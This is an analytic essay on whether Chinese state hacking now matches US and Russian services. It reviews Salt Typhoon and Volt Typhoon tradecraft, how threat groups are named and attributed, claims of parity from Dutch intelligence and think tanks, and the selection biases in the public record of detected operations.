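# Whether Chinese state hacking now matches the best Western and Russian services

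## What is being compared, and which services are involved?

State hacking is when governments break into other people's computer networks to collect intelligence, prepare for war or do damage. The United States, Britain, Russia and China all do it on a large scale and in secret, so outsiders know their work mainly from operations that were detected or leaked. A growing number of officials and investigators believe China's hackers now match the best of the others. They are comparing tradecraft, meaning the methods a service uses to break in, stay hidden, take what it wants and avoid being identified.

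### The stages of an intrusion

Rob Joyce divided an intrusion into six phases in *Disrupting Nation State Hackers* (2016), a public talk he gave while running the hacking unit of the US National Security Agency (NSA). The security writer Bruce Schneier listed them in *NSA's TAO Head on Internet Offense and Defense* as reconnaissance, initial exploitation, establishing persistence, installing tools, moving laterally, and collecting and carrying off data. MITRE, a US non-profit that maintains a widely used catalogue of attack techniques, divides the same process into 15 goals.

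One well-documented Chinese case covers most of these stages. Since at least 2021, operators whom Microsoft calls Salt Typhoon have been breaking into telephone and internet companies around the world. The fullest official account of their methods is *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide* (2025), by the NSA, the FBI and CISA (the US civilian cybersecurity agency). Agencies from 13 countries signed it.

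In reconnaissance, operators find out what equipment a target runs, who looks after it and which parts face the internet. They then usually get in by tricking someone, for instance with a deceptive email (phishing), or by exploiting a software flaw. A zero-day is a flaw that attackers exploit before the software's maker has a fix for it. Known flaws, which already have a fix, stay useful for years against owners who never install it. The Salt Typhoon operators had great success with known flaws, including one from 2018, and by August 2025 the agencies had not seen them use a zero-day. Most of those flaws were in edge devices, the routers, firewalls and VPN gateways that sit between a network and the internet. These devices suit spies because they seldom run the monitoring software that companies put on laptops and servers.

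The intruder then needs persistence, a way to get back in, because a restart, an update or a changed password may shut him out. The classic method is an implant, hidden software that keeps his access open. The Salt Typhoon operators often changed the settings of the routers they had taken over instead. They added their own addresses to the list of permitted visitors (commonly named "access-list 20"), opened extra remote-login services on unusual ports, and built tunnels of a kind that an administrator might expect to find there. Defenders call this approach living off the land, which means using tools already on the victim's systems instead of bringing in malware. *Here to stay*, a study by MERICS, a German research institute on China, gives another example. Volt Typhoon, a Chinese group, disguised its work in US infrastructure as routine administration and sent its traffic through hijacked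 devices belonging to households and small firms.

The intruder moves from the first machine to others on the network (lateral movement), often with stolen passwords. Salt Typhoon also used the trusted links between telecoms providers, or between a provider and its customers, to reach networks it had not broken into directly.

How an intrusion ends depends on its mission. A spy copies data and sends it out, which is called exfiltration. Salt Typhoon's operators sometimes set routers to duplicate the traffic passing through them. A saboteur causes damage. The BadRabbit attack of October 2017, which the UK government's *UK exposes Russian cyber attacks* attributes to Russian military intelligence, encrypted hard drives and disrupted the Kyiv metro and Odesa airport. A third option is pre-positioning, in which the intruder does no harm for now but keeps the access for a crisis.

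Throughout an operation, operators also delete tools and logs or make the logs misleading. Some of Salt Typhoon's tricks made a router record the intruder's commands as if they came from inside the network. Many companies keep their logs for only 90 days, and espionage often goes undiscovered for longer, so the record of how the intruder got in is gone by the time anyone looks. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), the yearly report of Google's incident-response firm Mandiant, put the median dwell time, the time between a break-in and its discovery, at 14 days across all the cases the firm handled in 2025 and at 122 days for espionage. Intruders using one implant, BRICKSTORM, stayed for nearly 400 days.

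### Six qualities that "sophisticated" runs together

Almost every victim of a breach calls the attackers sophisticated. *The Legend of Sophistication in Cyber Operations*, a paper from Harvard's Belfer Center, compares two cases from 2015. One was Equation, a group that very probably belonged to the NSA. The Russian security company Kaspersky considered it the most advanced group it had ever seen. The other was a series of breaches at the British telecoms company TalkTalk, which also called the attack "sophisticated". Police arrested three teenagers and a 20-year-old over the breaches. Victims have reasons to exaggerate their attackers' skill, since it excuses weak defences and helps an insurance claim. Security firms also have a reason to exaggerate, because it helps them sell their products.

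Even people who use the word "sophisticated" honestly disagree about what it means. The Belfer paper grades operations on criteria such as where the tools come from, how well the operators test them, how hard they are to remove and how many basic mistakes the operators make. Joseph Lin, head of the company Twenty Technologies, argued in *Taking a Bigger Byte* (2026), his testimony to a US congressional commission, that sophistication now lies increasingly in speed and scale. In his view, a service that repeatedly turns ordinary weaknesses into lasting access has mature capability, whether or not its code is elegant. Two experts using these different standards could agree on every fact about Salt Typhoon and still rank it differently.

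For comparing countries, it helps to keep six qualities apart.

| Quality | Meaning | What an outsider can observe |
|---|---|---|
| Technical skill | Finding unknown flaws and building tools that work against hard targets | Zero-days and custom code that investigators recover |
| Stealth | Keeping the victim from noticing | Dwell time, and who finally found the intrusion |
| Persistence | Holding on to access when defenders try to remove it | How deep the implant sits, and whether the intruder survives a clean-up |
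| Operational security | The care operators take not to expose themselves, their tools or their employer | Tools and servers that recur across victims; officers whom prosecutors can name |
| Scale | How many operations a service can run at once | Counts of victims, sectors and countries |
| Physical or military effects | Breaking equipment or hampering armed forces | Outages and wrecked machines, or access to the systems that control them |

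A service can be strong in one of these and weak in another. Stuxnet, the worm that destroyed centrifuges while hiding the damage from their operators, was tested at an elaborate site, but its operational security was rather poor. Unlike most hackers, the makers of Project Sauron, an espionage toolkit that Kaspersky and Symantec exposed, used different servers and techniques for each target so that one discovery would not give away the rest. The toolkit was in use for at least five years before anyone reported it.

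The evidence is also much better for some of these comparisons than for others. On scale, MERICS cites a European database with 240 attacks from China and 158 from Russia between 2005 and 2023, but adds that the data probably undercount attacks by democracies. Military effects are the hardest to judge, at least for China. MERICS found that Chinese groups had not yet moved to disruption, so any judgment depends on what they could do with the access they hold. In their 2026 threat assessment, which Lin quotes, the US intelligence agencies forecast that if the United States intervened in a war over Taiwan, Chinese attacks would probably cause "significant but recoverable disruptions to the transportation sector".

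A claim that China has caught up may concern either the best operation a state can mount (the upper end) or the quality of its everyday operations (typical quality). The two can differ widely, because a sensible service saves its best tools for targets that need them. Equation could hide an implant in the built-in software of hard drives from 12 manufacturers, where it would survive a complete wipe of the disk, but researchers believe the group used it only five times. RAND, a US research organisation, also grades operations rather than countries, in tiers that run from amateurs (OC1) to the top-priority operations of the most capable states (OC5).

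### The services

On the Western side, the NSA intercepts foreign communications for the United States. Its hacking unit was Tailored Access Operations, which Joyce took over in 2013. The CIA is best known for running human agents but also has its own hackers. GCHQ is Britain's counterpart to the NSA, and its National Cyber Security Centre publishes many of the British findings on Russian hacking.

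Russia has three competing services, as the Congressional Research Service's *Russia's Foreign Intelligence Services* (2025) explains. The GRU is the military intelligence service, and its often brazen operations include sabotage. The SVR is the civilian foreign intelligence service. US authorities hold it responsible for the SolarWinds compromise, in which spies hid malicious code in updates to widely used network software. The FSB is chiefly a domestic security service, but it also hacks abroad through Centre 16 and Centre 18, according to the UK government's *Russia's FSB malign activity* (2023).

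The Ministry of State Security (MSS) is China's main civilian intelligence service, and Lin associates it with long, covert access. The Cyberspace Force has been the cyber branch of the People's Liberation Army (PLA) since 19 April 2024, when, according to Grey Dynamics' *China’s Intelligence Community*, the PLA dissolved the Strategic Support Force and divided up its work. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China’s Cyber Capabilities* (2022) records that the Strategic Support Force had plans to attack American military assets and critical infrastructure in a crisis or war. The Ministry of Public Security, the national police, hacks mostly for control at home and to pursue critics abroad. Private contractors work for all three, and the agencies' account of Salt Typhoon names three companies that supplied both the PLA and the MSS.

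### Why one group has several names

Investigators usually start with traces of an intrusion, such as malware, internet addresses or a list of victims, rather than with a particular service. Attribution, which means establishing which group or state was behind an operation, consists largely of linking these traces across intrusions. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, first identifies an activity cluster, then a temporary group, and finally a named actor. Shared methods and private tools provide strong links. MERICS considers a match between the target and a government's known goals the weakest basis for attribution.

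Each security company does this with its own customers' data, most of which it cannot share, and then picks its own names. CrowdStrike uses animals. In OPERATOR PANDA, "PANDA" stands for China and "OPERATOR" for the telecoms targets, as CrowdStrike's *Naming Names* explains. Microsoft uses weather, with typhoons for China and blizzards for Russia. Many older names are a number after the letters APT, for "advanced persistent threat", a common term for state-backed intruders. Google also numbered groups this way until July, when Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Updated Cyber Threat Actor Naming System* (2026) replaced the numbers with pairs of words. Google kept the prefix UNC, for "uncategorized", for clusters that analysts are still sorting out.

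| Probable employer | Microsoft | CrowdStrike | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies serving the PLA and MSS | Salt Typhoon | OPERATOR PANDA | UNC5807 |
| Chinese state (also hacks for money) | Brass Typhoon | Wicked Panda | SPIRE CASTLE, formerly APT41 |
| GRU, Unit 26165 | Forest Blizzard | Fancy Bear | LAKE RELIC, formerly APT28 |
| SVR | Midnight Blizzard | Cozy Bear | ICE RELIC, formerly APT29 |

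The rows make these groups look more clearly defined than they are. Salt Typhoon is also called RedMike and GhostEmperor, and the NSA, CISA and FBI warn that its five names may not correspond exactly to the activity the agencies track. MITRE defines a group as a cluster of activity and says that one organisation's cluster may only partly overlap with another's. A named group is therefore a set of intrusions that an analyst has grouped together, which may or may not be the work of a single office under one boss.

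Analysts at first attributed every intrusion involving Winnti, a remote-control tool, to a single "Winnti Group", but later found that several separate groups had been using it. *Hesperus is Phosphorus* (Roa, Suarez-Roman and Tapiador, 2025), which recounts this mistake, collected 3,287 names for hacking groups and merged those that public sources treat as equivalent, leaving 977 clusters. Most clusters held one name. The largest held 520, linked through groups with historical ties to the PLA, and the paper found that false equivalences and shared tools inflate clusters like this one. Group names are therefore a less reliable guide to who did what for China than for any other country.

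Similar names can also mislead. Just Security's *Call Them What They Are* criticises the names Salt Typhoon and Volt Typhoon for sounding related, even though the first group gathers intelligence from telecoms companies and the second prepares to disrupt American infrastructure. Calling either one "careful" or "sloppy" describes a set of intrusions that someone has grouped together, which may mix the work of two employers or include only part of the work of one.

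### Chinese hacking in the early 2010s

A decade and a half ago, Chinese operations were known for volume and carelessness. MERICS describes the early campaigns as high-volume phishing. Most of the hackers worked in the PLA itself, so Western investigators who traced an attack could often name the military unit. Such exposures and US indictments became frequent between 2009 and 2015. In the most famous case, in 2013, Mandiant tied a group it called APT1 to the PLA's Unit 61398. The Belfer Center judged many of APT1's capabilities "not incredibly novel". Another group, APT30, used the same tools for years, which was poor operational security because one discovery can then lead investigators to all the other victims. APT1 still kept access to its victims' networks for about a year on average and for nearly five years in the longest case, so its crude methods were evidently good enough for the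 defences of the time. After 2015 the PLA turned towards preparing for combat, while the MSS and its contractors took over much of the spying. MERICS sees a considerable rise in both the volume and the sophistication of Chinese hacking from 2016 on.

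## Who says China has reached the top, and what exactly do they claim?

Some researchers and officials now think that the rise MERICS dates from 2016 has brought China level, or nearly level, with the United States in state hacking. Some of them mean skill, but more mean how many networks China gets into or how important those networks are.

### The Dutch assessment

The most direct official statement comes from the MIVD, the Dutch military intelligence service. In its annual report, *Openbaar jaarverslag 2025*, published on 21 April 2026, the service says China is now "probably" on an equal footing with the United States in offensive cyber capabilities.

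That judgment begins with "all in all" and follows three sentences about the Chinese military. The PLA reorganised its cyber units in 2024 and pooled their technical capabilities. In 2025 this allowed Chinese hackers to keep changing their tools and infrastructure and to respond very flexibly to opportunities. The MIVD estimates that China can therefore combine cyber operations with military ones better than before. The passage contains nothing about American capabilities, so it gives only one side of the comparison. It also doesn't mention the MSS, although the MSS and its contractors do much of China's spying.

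A box on the same page gives some further support. Chinese hackers can draw on a large network of companies and research institutes with specialist knowledge of Western hardware and software. They use zero-days and quickly turn newly published flaws into working attacks. The MIVD also found that several parts of one PLA unit were competing to find flaws in the same type of edge device. That suggests plenty of people and money, though it could also reflect poor coordination.

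The word "offensive" here covers more than sabotage. The civilian service, the AIVD, also uses "offensive cyber programme" for North Korea's theft of cryptocurrency and Iranian spying on dissidents. The Dutch word for capabilities, *capaciteiten*, can also mean capacities. Equal footing could therefore mean equal skill, equal resources or a mix of the two, and the MIVD does not say which.

The MIVD also thinks that defenders probably detect and then contain only a limited share of Chinese operations against Dutch interests, though it gives no percentage. That share excludes intrusions that defenders noticed but failed to stop. The Record's *China’s cyber capabilities now equal to the US, warns Dutch intelligence* instead says that only a fraction are ever detected, and adds that the operations are so sophisticated that agencies regularly miss them. The Dutch text is milder, calling the threat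 extensive and professional and saying that detection and response often fall short. It also counts groups that opportunistically hit whatever network is vulnerable. Many ordinary break-ins could overwhelm Dutch defenders as easily as a few highly skilled ones, so the estimate is evidence of the number of Chinese operations as well as how hard they are to detect.

The MIVD has first-hand experience of Chinese hacking. In February 2024 it revealed that Chinese hackers had used a flaw in a FortiGate firewall to break into a separate network at the Dutch defence ministry. As an allied service, it may also know things about American capabilities that it can't publish. But its director uses the foreword to call for a new intelligence law, so the service has some interest in making the threat sound severe.

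Members of parliament sent the defence minister written questions about the report, on subjects from drones to staff shortages, but none asked about its comparison of China with the United States. In her reply of 29 June, *Beantwoording Schriftelijk Overleg over de Militaire Inlichtingen- en Veiligheidsdienst*, Yeşilgöz-Zegerius (2026) wrote that the Chinese threat to Dutch technology was as high as ever, but gave no grounds for the parity judgment. Some members did ask for the assumptions behind a different estimate, of how soon Russia could fight a limited war against NATO. She refused, saying that explaining the sources would harm national security. She would probably have answered a question about China the same way.

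The MIVD's director, Vice Admiral Peter Reesink, went a little further in an interview after the report came out. Mackrael and Michaels, in *China’s cyberspying targets Western defense industry, Dutch intel chief says*, report him as saying that China's cyber-espionage capabilities are now as sophisticated as America's. His claim is narrower than the annual report's because it covers only spying, but it is plainly about quality. A year earlier he had sounded less sure of what his service knew. The Gaze's *Dutch Spy Chief*, citing Politico, quotes him on China's cyber system: "we are not able to have a full grasp on what they can do." It is hard to see how the MIVD could rank that system precisely a year later, so the "probably" in its report should be taken seriously.

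### The think tanks

Nikita Shah, a senior fellow at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, makes the boldest claim in print. In CSIS's *Why China Is Now a Peer Competitor to the United States* (May 2026), she argues that China is a peer in cyberspace generally and "even outpaces" the United States in some areas, including offensive capabilities. She cites the Dutch assessment, but the MIVD said only that China was "probably" equal, which can't support a claim that China is ahead. Because Shah relies on the MIVD, the two also shouldn't count as independent opinions.

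Her argument has four parts, which she calls sophistication, scale, stealth and strategy. Under sophistication she mostly lists Chinese hackers' victims: energy, transport and water systems, the US Treasury, the National Guard, and the systems that police use for wiretaps. She adds that two years after the discovery of Salt Typhoon, the United States still can't say with confidence that the intruders are gone. That is good evidence of persistence. The list of victims is weaker evidence of skill, because a break-in depends as much on the victim's defenses as on the attacker's ability.

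Shah is most convincing on scale. Universities, hacking competitions and militia units train hundreds of thousands of recruits. Private companies hunt for zero-days, and the law requires them to give what they find to the state. She thinks this system can rebuild itself faster than the United States can disrupt it. Her argument about stealth also depends mostly on scale. Chinese operators break in through edge devices, use tools already on the victim's systems and hide their traffic in networks of hijacked machines. Shah concedes that these methods might not seem so significant by themselves, but she thinks China stands out because thousands of operators use them at once, which makes their work much harder to detect and attribute.

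Shah's fourth quality, strategy, means choosing targets well and sticking to a plan for years. None of the six qualities of tradecraft corresponds to it, and a country with mediocre hackers could excel at it. Shah herself warns against painting China as "10,000 feet tall".

The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), another American think tank, published a longer study in September 2026, *The Cyber Gap*, by Ferren, Segal and Doshi. It says that over the past decade China has built an apparatus "whose sophistication, scale, and strategic alignment rivals that of the United States". Ferren helped write the US government's 2023 cybersecurity strategy.

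"Rivals" is a looser word than "equals", and the rest of their argument mainly concerns the gap between what China can threaten and what America can defend or deter. They say that China keeps dormant access to water, power, telecoms and transport systems for leverage in peacetime and to cause havoc in a war. American attempts to deter China have not changed its behaviour, and American hacking operations have disrupted individual Chinese campaigns without much damaging the apparatus behind them.

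They attribute this to both Chinese strength and American neglect, by which they mean insecure products, old equipment and unsteady policy. If they are right, a less capable attacker could have achieved some of China's success. They also say that the US government and its private partners have limited insight into the scope and methods of Chinese activity. That is a good reason to worry about what remains unknown, but it also makes it harder to check whether "rivals" is accurate.

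The two think tanks disagree about AI. Shah repeats suggestions that China may have built a system for finding software flaws that is years ahead of the American one, while the CFR study puts the United States ahead, but only by months.

Two other essays make similar-sounding claims about different things. In Statecraft & Strategy's *A Widening Chinese Challenge in Cyberspace* (2026), Amy McAuliffe and James Mulvenon argue that China has gone from mostly spying to being capable of "strategic-level cyber effects". They say this became clear in May 2023, when the United States warned about Volt Typhoon. They compare China with its own past and judge its ability to cause physical or military effects. Stanford FSI's *China Is Winning the Cyberwar* starts from the United States' failure to defend its phone networks against Salt Typhoon. A country can be winning in that sense without being the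 better hacker, if its opponent has more to lose and guards it badly.

### Governments and incident responders

The US government is more careful than the think tanks. In their 2025 threat assessment, quoted in The Record, the US intelligence agencies credited China with "formidable cyber capabilities" and the demonstrated ability to compromise American infrastructure, but they did not declare parity. According to CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, the agencies usually describe China as the most persistent and active cyber threat to American networks. "Most active" describes scale. "Persistent" might mean that Chinese hackers can hold on to access, but it could just as well mean that they keep trying.

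The agencies are also more cautious about physical effects, forecasting "recoverable" disruption in a war over Taiwan, which is less severe than the havoc the CFR paper describes.

Allied governments mostly describe Chinese hacking methods without ranking China's capability against other countries'. This year, for example, Britain joined the United States and others in an advisory about the covert networks that Chinese groups use to disguise their traffic. The Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) has also assessed that the Chinese group Volt Typhoon is preparing access for a future conflict.

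Counts of zero-days come closer to a measurement. Google's threat analysts reported in March 2026, according to The Record, that China-linked groups had doubled their use of zero-days in 2025 and remained the most prolific state-sponsored users of them. *Cyber menu 2025*, from Estonia's cybersecurity agency RIA, also calls China the biggest exploiter of zero-days. These counts are some evidence of technical skill, because it is hard to find or buy unknown flaws and turn them into reliable attacks. But they measure volume, and they include only the zero-days that somebody detected.

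Kevin Mandia founded the incident-response firm that exposed APT1 in 2013, and few people have spent longer responding to Chinese intrusions. In ITPro's *China has almost doubled their aggression in cyber*, an account of his talk at a 2025 security conference, he blamed the increase in aggression on the lack of agreed rules and did not say that the hackers had become twice as skilled. He also admitted that he had been wrong to dismiss basic security measures as useless against the best attackers. He said some of the most damaging breaches now exploit flaws for which a fix already exists.

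### The rankings of 2020 to 2022

Two institutions have tried to rank countries systematically. In 2021 the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), based in London, put the United States alone in its first tier and China in the second, along with Russia and several American allies. It rated China higher for offensive operations, judging that China and Russia "probably surpass all other states except the US" (quoted in Verdict). The IISS based this on the size of their offensive forces, their operational experience, the reach of their spying and the clarity of their political direction. Most of these measure scale and purpose, so a country could score well on them even if its operators were careless.

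The IISS gave most weight to domestic technology companies when ranking countries overall, which is why it thought China had the best chance of challenging the United States. Within days of the report, Beecroft (2021) replied in *The West Should Not Be Complacent About China's Cyber Capabilities* that Chinese leaders were following a long-term strategy and that the West would be unwise to underestimate them.

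Harvard's Belfer Center used a different method and got a different result. Its National Cyber Power Index combines many indicators of countries' intentions and capabilities in cyberspace. CyberScoop's *Chinese cyber power is neck-and-neck with US, Harvard research finds* covers the first edition, from 2020, and reports that China had closed the gap in surveillance (chiefly of groups at home), cyber defence and the growth of a commercial cyber industry. None of these areas shows how well a country breaks into foreign networks, so the headline can be correct and still be weak evidence of hacking skill.

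A second edition of the index followed in 2022. Both rankings are now out of date, because they came out before the main developments that people cite when they argue for parity today: the first American warning about Volt Typhoon, the discovery of Salt Typhoon in American phone networks, and the PLA's reorganisation.

### The case against parity

The political scientist Jon Lindsay made the classic sceptical argument in a 2015 policy brief for the Belfer Center. According to Defense Daily's summary, he thought that the US government was exaggerating Chinese capabilities and that the American advantage was growing. He considered the mistrust this exaggeration created on both sides a greater danger. His brief has some value as a warning about exaggeration in these debates, but it describes Chinese hacking in the APT1 era, a year before the start of the improvement that MERICS reports.

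A more current objection is that people mistake scale for skill. Salt Typhoon is the best test of this, because Shah calls it the most revealing case of how far China's technical capabilities have come. Yet as far as the agencies could tell, its operators got in through known flaws. Shah was impressed by the next stage, when the intruders sifted an enormous amount of stolen data to find particular people, including Donald Trump and JD Vance. That shows skill at analysing data, which is different from skill at breaking in. She suspects that they used large language models to do it, but this is an inference from the result.

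There are two good replies to the objection. A sensible service saves its best tools for hard targets, so easy victories don't show that it can't breach the hard ones. And Lin, who judges sophistication largely by speed and scale, would reject the distinction. His standard makes sense for someone defending a thousand ordinary networks, but it is less useful to someone with one very well-defended network, who needs to know what China can do when the old flaws are all fixed.

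The doubts are strongest about physical effects. At the conference where Mandia spoke, the journalist Nicole Perlroth said that officials believe China can cross from office networks into the systems that run machinery, but "we haven't seen it yet". MERICS found the same. Either restraint or a lack of ability could explain this, and access alone doesn't show which.

### Measured against whom?

Sorted by the quality they concern and by the comparison they make, the recent statements look like this:

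| Statement | Qualities it mainly concerns | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| MIVD, April 2026: probably on an equal footing | Unspecified; the grounds point to technical skill, scale and military effects | United States |
| Reesink, April 2026: espionage as sophisticated | Technical skill, perhaps stealth | United States |
| CSIS, May 2026: peer competitor | Scale, persistence, stealth | United States and its "other adversaries" |
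| Ferren and colleagues, September 2026: rivals the United States | Scale, possible physical effects | United States |
| Statecraft & Strategy, October 2026: capable of strategic effects | Physical or military effects | China's own past |
| US intelligence agencies: most active and persistent threat | Scale, perhaps persistence | Other threats to American networks |
| Google: most prolific state user of zero-days | Technical skill, scale | All other states |
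| Mandia, 2025: aggression almost doubled | Scale | China's own past |

The claims in the middle column barely cover operational security. Shah comes closest, saying that covert networks make Chinese operations harder to attribute. Nobody in the table claims that Chinese operators protect their tools, identities or employer as carefully as American operators do.

Russia is nearly absent from the last column. Shah writes that China has "eclipsed" America's other adversaries, which must include Russia, but all her evidence is about China. Google's count puts China ahead of every other state on one measure. Reesink made the clearest comparison when he told Politico in 2025 that he would call China "more threatening than Russia" in cyberspace. But a threat depends on intentions and resources as well as skill, so even his comparison doesn't show whose hackers are better.

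In its annual report, the Dutch MIVD treats China and Russia differently. It says that Russia's ability to carry out cyberattacks is growing, and that a rising number of Russian groups work quickly because they automate part of their attacks. Their operations range from fairly simple phishing to advanced malware. But the MIVD does not rank Russia against anyone else. The AIVD says only that the threat from both countries' programmes remained as high as ever.

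The MIVD's own evidence arguably favours Russia on one point. Part of its case for Chinese parity is that the PLA can now integrate hacking better with military operations, but this is an estimate about a force with little combat experience. The Russian army already combines the two in Ukraine, where it uses hacked information about troop movements and soldiers' locations in its operations.

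## How can secret services be ranked from the operations that were caught?

An operation enters the public record only if a defender finds it and someone then decides to publish it. Many operations drop out at each step, and the kinds that drop out differ by country. Stealthy operations are harder to find than clumsy ones, so the record lacks much of every service's best work. Western security companies also see little of what Western services do, and publish only part of what they see.

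### A worked example with invented numbers

Imagine two services, A and B, that each run 100 operations in an invented example. B is better because 60 of its operations are elite, compared with 20 of A's. Defenders catch 5% of elite operations and 50% of ordinary ones. They publish everything they catch from A but only a quarter of what they catch from B, perhaps because B belongs to an ally.

| | Service A | Service B |
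|---|---|---|
| Elite operations | 20 | 60 |
| Ordinary operations | 80 | 40 |
| Elite operations caught (5%) | 1 | 3 |
| Ordinary operations caught (50%) | 40 | 20 |
| All operations caught | 41 | 23 |
| Operations published | 41 | about 6 |

Counting the published cases would make A look about seven times as active as B, although the two are equally active. A reader could still correctly conclude that A can mount an elite operation, because defenders caught one, and that it runs plenty of ordinary ones. The same reasoning fails for B. Of the 23 B operations that defenders caught, 20 were ordinary, so even someone who saw all 23 would wrongly conclude that B's typical work is ordinary.

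The share of elite operations among those caught is a better guide. It is 13% for B and 2% for A, which puts the services in the right order, though both figures are far too low. But this works only because defenders are equally good at catching both services. It also depends on very few cases. At a detection rate of 5%, each elite operation caught represents 20 that took place. If defenders had happened to catch two of A's instead of one, the estimate for A would be 40 elite operations, twice the true number.

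A lack of published operations is even harder to interpret. If defenders published everything they caught, the chance that none of B's 60 elite operations became public would be less than 5%, so a blank record would be good evidence that B had no such programme. If they publish a random quarter of what they catch, the chance rises to about 47%, and a blank record is very weak evidence.

In reality nobody knows the detection rates, and the MIVD's estimate for Chinese operations is too vague to fill the gap.

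### What security companies publish

Most public evidence about state hacking comes from security companies, and their free reports are partly advertising. For *A tale of two cybers*, Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay (2020) collected 629 such reports from 2009 to 2018, along with 71 from independent research centres. They argue that companies favour cases with an unusual method, a prominent victim and a prominent attacker, ideally a rival of their customers' country. A researcher at one company told them that a case needs something new, such as a zero-day, to get a public report.

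They tested this on attacks against activists, journalists and other civil society groups. Of the 40 campaigns that companies had traced to a country, 35 led to China, Russia or Iran, and none to a Western government. The independent centres, by contrast, traced more campaigns to other governments, such as Mexico's and Ethiopia's, than to those three. This shows that attacks by other governments could be found, but it doesn't prove that the companies' picture is wrong, since the independent centres choose their cases too.

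Because companies prefer to report unusual methods, they also pass over some of the least skilled Chinese hacking. In 2016 and 2017, somebody ran a phishing campaign against Tibetan activists that probably cost about $1,000. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, found the operator sloppy and suspected a low-level contractor. No company had reported the campaign. One company wrote about the same operator six months after Citizen Lab, when the operator's methods had improved. The published record of Chinese hacking therefore probably lacks some of the clumsiest operations as well as the best.

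For Western services the gap is much larger. The best-known example is the spying tool Regin, which The Intercept (2014) linked to British and American operations against the Belgian phone company Belgacom and the European Union. By then several security companies had known about Regin for some time. Kaspersky had tracked it for years and, according to Techdirt's *Security Researchers Withheld Regin Malware Details For 'Global Security' Reasons* (2014), rushed out its report when a competitor seemed about to publish. Ronald Prins, whose firm Fox-IT was hired to remove Regin from Belgacom's network, said the firm "didn't want to interfere with NSA/GCHQ operations".

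Other companies had more ordinary reasons for keeping quiet. *Antivirus Companies Should Be More Open About Their Government Malware Discoveries* reports that customers of the Finnish company F-Secure had asked it to do so. Schneier himself guessed that the companies didn't want to publish an incomplete picture. Even that innocent motive would bias the record, because the most complex tools take the longest to understand.

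Governments may not need to ask companies not to publish. A former American intelligence official told CyberScoop that officials use personal relationships to get advance warning of important research, but knew of no outright request not to publish. *The rise of responsible behavior*, by Yoffe, Matania and Sommer, describes how Western companies balance commercial interests against national security when they report on Western hackers.

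Companies in rival countries fill only part of the gap. *Understanding patterns of cyber conflict coverage in media* singles out Russia's Kaspersky for publishing on Western operations that few others covered. Chinese companies have also started to publish. Lawfare did not doubt that the NSA hacks Chinese targets, but it judged Chinese reports on NSA hacking "woefully lacking in concrete information". Leaks help more, because they can expose operations that no defender caught. But a leak shows one service at one moment, and not every country has had an equally detailed leak.

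Security companies sometimes avoid naming China for commercial reasons too. In February, Claims Journal (2026) reported that Palo Alto Networks had dropped China's name from a report on a global spying campaign. Two people familiar with the matter said the company feared retaliation against itself or its clients. Beijing had just banned the software of about 15 American and Israeli security companies, including Palo Alto's. Such a campaign still appears in the record, but nobody can count it as Chinese with confidence.

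Governments often know more about a hack than private security firms do but disclose less. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the US government often lets private firms name foreign hackers, which protects its own intelligence capabilities and keeps its options for retaliation open. After the 2016 break-in at the Democratic National Committee, for instance, CrowdStrike publicly explained within weeks why it blamed Russia, while the government took months longer.

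### Reasons to exaggerate

Ben Buchanan argues in a Belfer Center paper on sophistication that victims and security companies both gain from exaggerating an attacker's skill. He adds that disclosure laws now force many victims to admit a breach, and so to explain it. The TalkTalk breach was described as sophisticated, although the intruders used SQL injection, typing database commands into a website's input fields. The technique was years old, and basic precautions stop it. The British regulator gave TalkTalk the largest fine it had issued up to that time.

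Security companies compete for attention, and Buchanan gives examples of the false or exaggerated claims that result. One firm blamed Russia for the 2014 attack on Sony, which North Korea carried out. Another announced that Iran was developing sophisticated ways to attack industrial machinery, a claim he considers overblown. In The Cipher Brief he adds that journalists seldom have the forensic data to check such claims.

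Officials compete for budgets and legal powers. The MIVD, for example, wants a new intelligence law. China's National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center has even claimed that American agencies invented Volt Typhoon to get more money from Congress. That accusation is self-serving, and the technical evidence of intrusions in several countries makes it hard to believe.

Someone with an incentive to exaggerate may still be telling the truth, but the incentive is a reason to give the word "sophisticated" almost no weight and to look instead at what the intruders built and did. Buchanan also warns against treating success as proof of sophistication, since the TalkTalk hackers succeeded and some well-equipped NSA operations presumably fail.

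### Why skilled services use simple methods

Buchanan argues that a good service uses the least sophisticated method that will do the job, a principle he calls the conservation of sophistication. Common tools are cheap, and operators already know how to use them. They also make attribution harder, because anyone could have used them. Custom tools can expose other operations, as happened to Equation when investigators found its code at important targets all over the world.

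If he is right, most of the operations that defenders catch will look ordinary whichever service ran them. But admirers of Chinese hackers or of the NSA could use the same argument to explain away every crude operation as a choice to hold back better tools.

Distinguishing simple methods from mistakes partly avoids this difficulty. A service may have good reason to use a public tool, but it gains nothing by wiping the wrong machines or leaving an officer's name in the code. Buchanan's example of a mistake is the 2014 attack on the Sands casino company, in which the intruders understood the network so poorly that their destructive code spread less than it could have. A service might send its second-best team because a target is easy, but that team's errors are still mistakes rather than sensible choices.

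Haste is another reason why able operators produce rough work. In *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021), Maschmeyer argues that hackers who want to cause an effect, such as a blackout, have to trade off speed, intensity and control. Speed is the time from the start of the operation to the effect. Intensity combines the severity of the effect for each victim with the number of victims. Control covers both the hacked system and what happens through it. Hackers work in secret on systems that other people designed, so they need time to study them. If they hurry, they make mistakes and defenders are more likely to notice, and if they spread to more machines, more victims might discover them.

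Two Russian attacks from 2017 show the trade-off within a single group, Sandworm. It prepared NotPetya in about six months. The malware spread automatically, destroyed data on an enormous scale and hit many victims outside Ukraine. BadRabbit used largely the same code but took about a year to prepare. Sandworm made the encryption reversible and kept the malware from spreading by itself, and the attack reached only about 200 targets. Anyone who knew of only one of these attacks would misjudge either how much damage Sandworm can do or how carefully it can work.

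This theory has limited use for judging China, because most known Chinese operations are espionage, which Maschmeyer (2022) says falls outside it in *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond*. He was replying to Healey (2022), who thinks, in *Cyber Operations and Maschmeyer's "Subversion Trilemma"*, that the trade-off also applies to spying and should include secrecy as a fourth item. Healey's example was Hafnium, a Chinese group that broke into more than 30,000 Microsoft Exchange mail servers and, in his view, gave up secrecy for speed and impact. Maschmeyer answered that the hackers began with quiet, small-scale spying and widened the campaign only after a security company detected them.

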